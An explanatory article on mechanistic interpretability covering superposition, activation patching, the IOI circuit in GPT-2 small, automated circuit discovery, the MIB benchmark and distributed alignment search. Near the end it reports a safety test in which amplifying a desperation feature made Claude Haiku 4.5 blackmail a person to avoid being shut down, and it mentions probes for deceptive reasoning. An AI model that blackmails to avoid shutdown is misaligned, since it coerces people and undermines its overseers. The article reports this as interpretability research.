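# Automated circuit discovery in transformers, and how it differs from locating a single concept

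## Transformers, features and circuits

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model. Given a text, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Anyone with a copy of the model can look at all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the weights alone do not explain a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that explanation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

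Researchers in this field look for features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that represents one concept, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a connected set of the model's parts that carries out one behaviour. At first, people found circuits by hand, one experiment at a time. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm for part of that search.

Indirect object identification (IOI) has become a standard test case for circuit discovery. An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The subject, John, occurs twice, and the indirect object, Mary, occurs once. A human reader would continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, also favours "Mary" over "John".

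### Inside the model

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each (an ordered list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small). These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

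Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. The closer the match, the more attention that position gets. The head then collects a value vector from each position in proportion to the attention and writes the result to the current position. Separate weights determine where a head attends and what information it moves. *Circuits Updates* (2025), from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes some simple types of head. A copy head makes the model more likely to output a token X when X is present. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before.

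An MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It processes each position's vector separately, through a few thousand units called neurons.

Neither kind of component overwrites the vector it receives; it adds its output to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. After $n$ components have written to it, the stream holds

$$x_n = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial vector and $c_i$ is the output of component $i$. A later component reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$, and multiplication distributes over a sum, so the component receives $Wx_0 + Wc_1 + \dots + Wc_n$. Every earlier component contributes its own term. A head in layer 9 therefore gets something directly from a head in layer 2, although six layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues describe such links as "virtual weights", which one can calculate by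 multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one.

This is why researchers draw the model as a graph with edges between non-adjacent layers. The nodes are the components, plus the input and the output, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read what it wrote. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, counting the inputs to a head's query, key and value separately. The graph slightly oversimplifies the model. Before each read, the model rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the whole sum. Heads and MLP layers are also nonlinear, so two contributions can have an effect together that neither has alone.

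### Features and superposition

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular prompt and, unlike its weights, they change from prompt to prompt. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among activations, and an activation vector can extend far along it, slightly or not at all. When researchers say that a model has a feature for some concept, they usually mean that its activations extend along a particular direction when the concept is present.

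The simplest feature would be a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such neurons in an image-recognition network, including some that respond to curves of one orientation. They also discuss a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron with several unrelated triggers is called polysemantic, and it makes a network hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, their connection could represent any of 25 links between meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

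Their explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length one, so that the activation vector is $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. Projecting $h$ onto $w_i$ to read the feature back gives

$$f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle.$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Perpendicular directions would remove it, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$. The number of almost perpendicular directions, however, grows exponentially with $n$. If few features are active at once, the interference stays small enough for the network's nonlinear steps to filter out most of it.

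*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Let $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 1. Then $h$ is positive when only $f_1$ is on and negative when only $f_2$ is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then zero, just as when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, or once in 10,000 inputs for $p = 0.01$. Small networks learn such codes in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were often active, it stored only the two most important. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

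Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore require, for superposition, that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover each feature. Experimenters can check both conditions in a toy model because they chose its features. In a trained language model, the features aren't known beforehand, so researchers have to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active units from a large dictionary.

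The concept of a feature is also imprecise. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition and worked with, roughly, "a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to", which they conceded is slightly circular.

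Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI task, defined it more coarsely as a subgraph of the model that is responsible for some behaviour, with whole attention heads as its nodes. In most later work, the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers.

### Activation patching

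A head that attends to "Mary" need not have any influence on the answer. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene on it. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it had on a different prompt, and it takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt, with Mary and John, and record the output.
2. Run a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except for a change that should alter the behaviour, and save the activations. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats here, so no single answer is right.
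3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with its saved value from the counterfactual prompt. Everything downstream computes as usual.

The effect of the patch is the change in output between the original run and the patched run. For IOI, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model on IOI, presumably under a stricter rule for what counts as correct.

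If overwriting a head sharply reduces the logit difference, the head carried information that differs between the two prompts. This test misses heads that do the same thing on both prompts, such as signaling that a name should come next, no matter how much the model depends on them.

Patching in this direction removes information and tests whether a component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call it noising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Denoising instead runs the model on the counterfactual prompt, restores one value from the original run, and tests whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

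Noising and denoising can give different results. If component C works only when A and B both give it the right input, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of them, noising A alone has no effect, because B still gives C the right input, but denoising A alone is enough to restore the behaviour. Denoising can also miss earlier components that the behaviour depends on, because a late component restored from the original run already carries the effects of everything upstream of it and can bring the behaviour back by itself.

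### A circuit found by hand

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research worked backwards from the output. They mainly used path patching, a variant of patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen receiver and holds the other heads fixed to isolate the direct connection. They began with the path from each head to the logits. Patching this path for three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. The researchers called these heads "name movers" because they attend from the final token to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

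That did not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into their queries pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so these heads normally suppress attention to it. Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. The S-inhibition heads read their values from heads that are active at the second "John" and detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

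| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | That the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" back to the first "John" | A record, stored at "went", that "John" came before |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | The same repeat signal, by another route |
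| S-inhibition | 4 | From the final token to the second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | From the final token to "Mary" | "Mary", raising its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the final token to "Mary" | The opposite, lowering its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varied; four behave much like name movers | Mostly "Mary", once the name movers are out of action |

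Together the heads find the names, discard the one that repeats, and output the one that remains. The negative name movers do not fit this procedure. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads keep the model from making overconfident predictions, which incur a high loss when they are wrong.

Separate experiments showed that the S-inhibition heads transmit both the name to avoid and the position to avoid. The researchers patched in activations from prompts that scrambled or reversed one signal at a time, and found that the logit difference is roughly $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

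Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. The name movers would look almost irrelevant if judged by that experiment alone.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average on three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. They also predicted that if the model discards whichever name repeats, an extra sentence repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding one made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. These results are decent evidence for the main mechanism, but the explanation is incomplete. The experiments did not intervene on the MLP layers, although knocking out all the MLP layers after the first makes the model fail at the task. For lack of time, the researchers also skipped some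 checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and they did not investigate how the induction heads come to signal a position.

Software ran the patching experiments, averaging the results for each path over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Between experiments, the researchers decided whether to trace a head's query, key or value next, inspected attention patterns, guessed at a function and designed a test for the guess. They then repeated the process one step further back. They acknowledged that some choices were arbitrary, such as the 2% threshold for selecting the eight backup heads.

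All this effort only partly explained one behaviour in a model that was tiny even by 2022 standards. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. In vision models, Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the manual process as slow and difficult to scale, and Conmy and colleagues saw reliance on human inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours.

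Conmy and colleagues also noticed that the manual studies had followed a similar routine. Researchers chose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it, and decided which parts of the model to treat as units. Then they patched repeatedly to remove the connections that did not matter. Conmy and colleagues automated this last step with a program called ACDC. People still had to choose the behaviour and the units, and to explain the connections that remained.

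## What a feature tells you and what a circuit tells you

Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" can search for a feature or a circuit. Searching for a feature could mean finding where the model represents the fact that "John" has already appeared. The result might be a direction in the activations of one layer. Searching for a circuit means finding which attention heads produce the answer and how they are connected.

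In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) call these semantic interpretation (identifying the properties a model represents and uses) and algorithmic interpretation (identifying the operations it performs on them). *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers first tested whether a model encoded a given property, then whether a given component caused a behaviour, and now look for the algorithm that connects the input to the behaviour.

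Features and circuits can overlap, because a circuit's nodes may themselves be features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Many search methods establish only that the activation predicts the concept.

### What goes in and what comes out

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that evaluates circuit searches and single-concept searches separately, on the same four tasks. For a circuit search, it supplies a model and a set of prompts, each paired with a fixed counterfactual prompt. The search method returns a score for every edge or component, and the highest-scoring ones form the circuit. The circuit succeeds if the model's predictions barely change when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the counterfactual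 prompt.

For a feature search, the benchmark also supplies a hypothesis about how the model solves the task, written as a small algorithm with named variables. In two-digit addition, one variable records whether to carry a one. The method has to find features in the model that play the same role. To check them, the benchmark runs the model on 17 + 25 but sets the proposed features to their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the features represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

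A feature search can also start without a concept. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large body of text, and it returns thousands of unlabelled units. Davies and Khakzar point out that this only postpones the human work, because someone has to interpret the units afterwards instead of labelling examples beforehand, and repeat this for every new dictionary.

| | Feature search | Circuit search |
|---|---|---|
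| What people supply | A concept and labelled examples, or a large body of text | Prompts that show a behaviour, counterfactual prompts, a metric and a choice of units |
| What comes out | A direction, neuron or learned unit, usually in one layer | A set of components and the edges between them |
| What counts as success | The activation follows the concept, and changing it changes the output accordingly | The circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated |
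| What remains unknown | What computes the feature, what reads it, and whether other features represent the same concept | What information the edges carry, and whether the circuit works on other prompts or is the only one |

### A feature without its connections

People usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These passages show when the feature is active, but not always why, because an attention head may have brought in the decisive information from a much earlier word. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) also note that one feature can respond to several concepts. They therefore group the passages by which heads and earlier features contributed to the activation, and describe each group separately.

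The passages are even weaker evidence of what the feature does next. Each unit in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines which activations switch the unit on, and a decoder vector, which the unit adds to the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat reading and writing as separate operations and compute both from the weights. In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of output tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". That share depends on thresholds Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples. The other features can still matter because they may change where a position attends in the next attention layer, or how much attention it receives, and a list of tokens would show neither effect.

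*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found the same split when amplifying features in Gemma 2. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 promoted forms of "hair", although none of the words that activated it most were among those it promoted. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Among 100 randomly chosen features per layer, few scored highly both for matching the input and for affecting the output. The features that matched the input were mostly in early layers, and those that affected the output were mostly in late ones.

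Finding one feature for a concept does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere, in a form nobody has found. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that even a dictionary's features are not guaranteed to form a complete list.

### A list of edges without an explanation

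A circuit search leaves out different information. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. Those researchers had also worked out that some early components respond to the "17" and that later ones raise the logits of larger numbers, which the 68 edges alone don't show.

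The IOI circuit has the same problem. An edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover looks the same in the graph whether it carries the name to avoid, that name's position, or both.

Drawing the graph also involves assumptions. Davies and Khakzar warn that treating each head as one node suggests it performs one operation, when it may perform several. They add that ablation can show that a subgraph contributes to a behaviour, but cannot rule out that another subgraph contributes as much. The circuit found also depends on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of one task can share few edges and reproduce the behaviour poorly on each other's prompts.

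### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a short study of features that look alike but have different effects. The features came from a transcoder, a sparse network that approximates a model's MLP layers. The team asked a model for a one-word answer to "What is the color of grass?", and it answered "Green".

Several features fired on the word "green" in this exchange. Two of them, A and B, were active on the same token and came from similar middle layers. Both activated most strongly on passages about the colour green in computer code, and both directly promoted tokens related to green. Anyone working from this information would probably have given them the same label. But the answer changed to "Red" when the researchers inhibited B and remained "Green" when they inhibited A.

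To find out why, the researchers looked at which later features A and B feed into. Any two transcoder features have a fixed virtual weight, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. On a given token, the earlier feature contributes its activation times this weight to the later feature's input. Virtual weights can be misleading because superposition can give two features overlapping vectors, and so a large weight, even if they are never active together.

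The team therefore ranked the connections by target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which takes into account how often and how strongly two features fire together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y_i x_j]}{\mathbb{E}[y_i]}\, U_{ij},$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $y_i$ is the activation of the later one, $U_{ij}$ is the virtual weight between them and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, counting most heavily the tokens on which the later one is strongly active. If the earlier feature has an activation of 2 whenever the later one fires, TWERA is twice the virtual weight. If the two never fire together, TWERA is zero.

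This makes the ranking depend on the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe earlier work in which TWERA values often differed substantially from the raw weights, so a different dataset could rank other connections highest. TWERA also leaves some interference. *Matryoshka attribution* reports that its own learned method separated the useful weights more cleanly on a toy model with known interference between weights.

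The ranking clearly distinguished the two green features. A fed into features for hex colour codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, including one that predicted the next digits of a code. B fed into features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". On this evidence, B should affect the answer about grass, and A should affect answers about colour codes. The researchers tested the prediction about A by asking "What is the hex value of green?". Inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

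A question about sapphires gave a similar result. Three features seemed related to blue, but their connections suggested that one was about colours in general, one about red, green and blue as a set, and one about naming the colour blue. Only inhibiting the last feature changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

To test whether such connections help more generally, the team assembled 10 groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but only one changed the answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, then ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. The team scored each ranking by the normalised rank of the correct feature, $(r-1)/(n-1)$, where $r$ is its position and $n$ is the number of candidates. A score of 0 means the correct feature came first, and random guessing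 would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it had only activating examples. Adding downstream connections helped more than adding promoted tokens. Even with all the information, the correct feature would rank between second and third in a group of five on average.

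The test also used only ten groups. Moving the correct feature from last place to first in one group, with the other nine unchanged, would produce about the whole improvement from 0.457 to 0.355. Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders, which evens out any preference for a position but doesn't add new groups. Because every group contained exactly one effective feature, the test doesn't measure how common such lookalikes are. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

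The team also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, usually refuses to do so. The researchers had found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation. The others fed into features about discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect.

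In each of these cases, the researchers learned what a feature does by also examining a small piece of a circuit, the next step downstream. They still had to inhibit or amplify the feature to confirm its role. The connections helped them choose which feature to test, which is valuable when there are many candidates.

### How many candidates there are

Arad and colleagues used dictionaries with about 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2. Someone looking for a single feature in one layer therefore has 16,000 candidates. In GPT-2 small, each of the 32,000 or so edges can be either in the circuit or outside it. This gives

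$$2^{32{,}000} \approx 10^{9{,}633}$$

possible subgraphs, far too many to test one by one.

Most of this difference comes from comparing single items with sets. If a concept is spread over several features, the candidates are sets of features, and a dictionary of 16,000 features has about $10^{4{,}816}$ possible sets. Conversely, a search for the single most important edge in GPT-2 small has only 32,000 candidates. A circuit search is larger mainly because a circuit is a set by definition, while people often hope to find a concept in one feature.

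A search can be feasible even when the number of candidates is huge. A list of 100 different numbers has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, but a computer can sort it with fewer than 600 comparisons because each comparison rules out many orders at once. Circuit searches also avoid checking every candidate. ACDC considers each edge once and removes it if doing so barely changes the output, so it needs roughly 32,000 tests instead of $10^{9{,}633}$. Mueller and colleagues note that faster methods estimate the effects of all edges in a number of model runs that does not grow with the number of edges.

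These shortcuts can miss the best circuit because edges interact. If every edge had a fixed effect and the effects added up, one could measure each edge once and keep those with the largest effects. But if either of two edges is enough, a method that scores each edge separately would discard both. ACDC would remove the first one it tested and keep the second, which had then become essential. Which edge it keeps therefore depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

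How hard it is to find a circuit depends on which properties the circuit must have. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for MLP networks, finding the smallest circuit that reproduces an output is intractable in the worst case. They also proved that finding a circuit that reproduces the output and has at least one indispensable neuron is tractable, even though both searches cover the same subsets of neurons.

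### When a feature is enough

Detecting a concept requires only a feature that reliably fires when the concept is present. A filter that flags French text works equally well whether or not anyone knows which heads recognise French. But a detector may respond to something that often accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, so it needs testing on texts that contain one without the other.

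A feature can also be enough for steering, which means changing activations to push the output towards a concept. The best feature for steering may differ from the best one for detection. Arad and colleagues discarded features that had little effect on the output and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. This raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Describing the desired concept in the prompt was still much more effective, scoring about 1.07.

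Explaining a behaviour takes more than locating a feature. Barez and colleagues use deception as an example. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, might indicate that a model is reasoning deceptively. Researchers would then need to intervene on the model to find out whether this was a false alarm. If it wasn't, they would need to study the mechanism to learn why the model deceives. Barez and colleagues also recommend studying the mechanism to show that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only show that it has one. They recommend it too when a safety guarantee must cover untested inputs. Such work takes more computing power and much more of the researchers' time.

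A circuit can help predict a model's behavior once someone has explained what its parts do. A list of the heads and edges in the IOI circuit would not, on its own, have suggested that repeating "Mary" causes errors.

The kind of circuit found also matters for repairing a behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself, and necessary if it overlaps with every sufficient circuit in the model. Disabling a necessary circuit stops the behaviour, but disabling one that is only sufficient may not, because another may take over, much as the backup name movers did in the IOI circuit. Barez and colleagues also warn that researchers may identify a mechanism correctly and still fail to control the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. A circuit can suggest where to make a repair, but researchers have to test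 the repaired model to know whether it worked.

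## Locating one concept and checking that the model uses it

To find a feature for a known concept, researchers choose the concept, a layer and a token position. They then look for a candidate feature there and intervene on it to check that the model uses it. Software does most of the searching and testing, but people make the initial choices, and a poor one can make the rest of the search pointless.

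### Choosing the concept and the place

The concept has to be precise enough to have a known value for every prompt. For example, whether an addition involves carrying a one has a definite answer, but people could disagree about whether a text is deceptive.

The token position matters because information in these models only moves forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The two sentences are identical up to and including "bar", so the model's activations at that token are identical too, and no method can tell from them whether the bar is a pub or a piece of metal.

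The right layer is harder to guess, because an early layer may not have computed the concept yet and a late one may contain only its consequences. Mueller and colleagues tried every layer for most tasks, but only at a few positions they selected by hand. For addition, these were the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. Knowing part of a circuit also narrows the search. In the IOI circuit, the residual stream after layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so it is a natural place to look for the signal that passes between them.

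### Finding a candidate

One of the simplest methods is to subtract averages. Given a set $H^+$ of activation vectors from texts with the concept and a set $H^-$ from texts without it, the candidate direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

To detect the concept in a new activation vector $h$, one computes the dot product $h \cdot w$. To steer the model towards the concept, one replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

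A linear probe learns the direction instead. It converts the dot product into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-h \cdot w})$, and training adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$-\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

averaged over the labelled examples, where $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.

The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Suppose one activation is the concept plus some noise, $c + n$, and another is the noise alone, $n$. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which gives exactly $c$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Steering along that direction would change both activations, although the concept affects only the first.

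A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z_f = \sigma(e_f \cdot x + b_f), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f.$$

Here $e_f$ is the encoder vector of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its decoder vector, $b_f$ is a constant and $b$ is a constant vector. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the function $\sigma$ sets a value to zero unless it reaches a learned threshold. Training minimises

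$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers usually treat the decoder vector $d_f$ as the feature's direction. To steer with feature $f$, they set its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$ and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The result is $x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$, so only the chosen feature's contribution changes.

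Class means, probes and SAEs are fitted without checking what happens when someone changes the activations, but distributed alignment search (DAS) includes that check in its search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS with a very small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive.

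To test whether $h_1$ represents the first input, we can run the network on (0, 1) while setting $h_1$ to the value it has on (1, 1). If $h_1$ represented the first input, the network would behave as if both inputs were 1. Instead, it computes $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$ and still outputs "false", because each hidden value mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees separates the inputs. Replacing only the first rotated coordinate with its value on (1, 1) and then undoing the rotation gives $0.60 + 1.28 - 1.8 = 0.08$, so the network outputs "true".

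In a language model nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. Let $h_o$ be the activation vector on the original prompt and $h_c$ the one on the counterfactual prompt. DAS replaces $h_o$ with

$$h' = h_o + R_k^{\top} R_k (h_c - h_o),$$

where the rows of $R_k$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one. This copies the counterfactual values along those $k$ directions and leaves everything else alone. Training adjusts the directions until the model's output after the replacement matches the output that a hypothesis predicts. The model's own weights stay fixed. The hypothesis can have several variables. Then, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, each variable gets its own subspace, and an extra subspace holds activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour.

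With DAS, the researcher must still choose the hypothesis, the layer, the position and the number of directions. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of directions.

### Testing the candidate on a carry

The replacement that DAS uses is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a precise prediction of the output, and it can test a candidate from any of these methods. The earlier test used 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47. The algorithm keeps the last digit, 2, but its tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so it outputs 32. If the model also outputs 32, the feature has acted as the carry. If it outputs 42, the intervention has not changed the result. If it outputs 77, the feature has transferred the other problem's whole answer.

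Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such tests in which the model and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(o,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{o \leftarrow c} = A_{o \leftarrow c}\big].$$

$D$ is a set of pairs of an original prompt $o$ and a counterfactual prompt $c$. $M_{o \leftarrow c}$ is the model's answer to $o$ with the candidate feature taken from $c$, and $A_{o \leftarrow c}$ is the algorithm's answer to $o$ with the variable taken from $c$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

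The score depends heavily on which pairs are used. Two random additions have the same carry about half the time, and then the intervention should leave the answer unchanged. Mueller and colleagues therefore made half of their pairs random and chose the other half so that the carry always differs, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where the answer to the first should fall from 92 to 82. With this mixture, an intervention that did nothing would still score about 25%.

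*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that perfect IIA on every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the model and in the algorithm. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of prompts.

### How the methods compare on MIB

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, applies this test to several methods on the same data. Its four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (MCQA), and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each colour question contains its answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", so the model only has to pick the right letter. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, but some do too poorly on some tasks to be worth studying there. For single-concept searches, the benchmark also uses RAVEL, a set of prompts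 about the country, continent and language of cities. Circuit searches and concept searches each have a public leaderboard with a private test set.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with a method that learns which items to select from a fixed list. The items were neurons (here, single coordinates of the activation vector), SAE features, or principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most. They also tried replacing the whole vector. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

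| Method | MCQA answer letter, Gemma-2 | MCQA answer position, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | City's continent, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
| Selected neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Selected principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| Selected SAE features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
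| Whole vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

DAS usually has the highest average, as expected, since it is the only method here that builds its directions specifically for the hypothesis. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative because the same procedure selected from both, using the same labels. SAE features generally did no better than neurons.

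For the answer letter, DAS scores much higher on average than copying the whole vector (95 against 61), but in its best layer the whole vector scores 100 and DAS 97. To see why, suppose the original question has choices A, B, C and D, with D correct, and the counterfactual question has choices P, Q, R and S, with Q correct. If the model first works out the answer's position and then looks up its letter, a middle layer may contain "second choice" but not yet "Q". Copying the whole vector from that layer makes the model answer B, which is correct when testing for the position but wrong when testing for the letter. In a later layer the vector may already contain "Q", so copying all of it works. DAS can also succeed in layers where the vector contains both the position and the letter, because it can copy one without the other.

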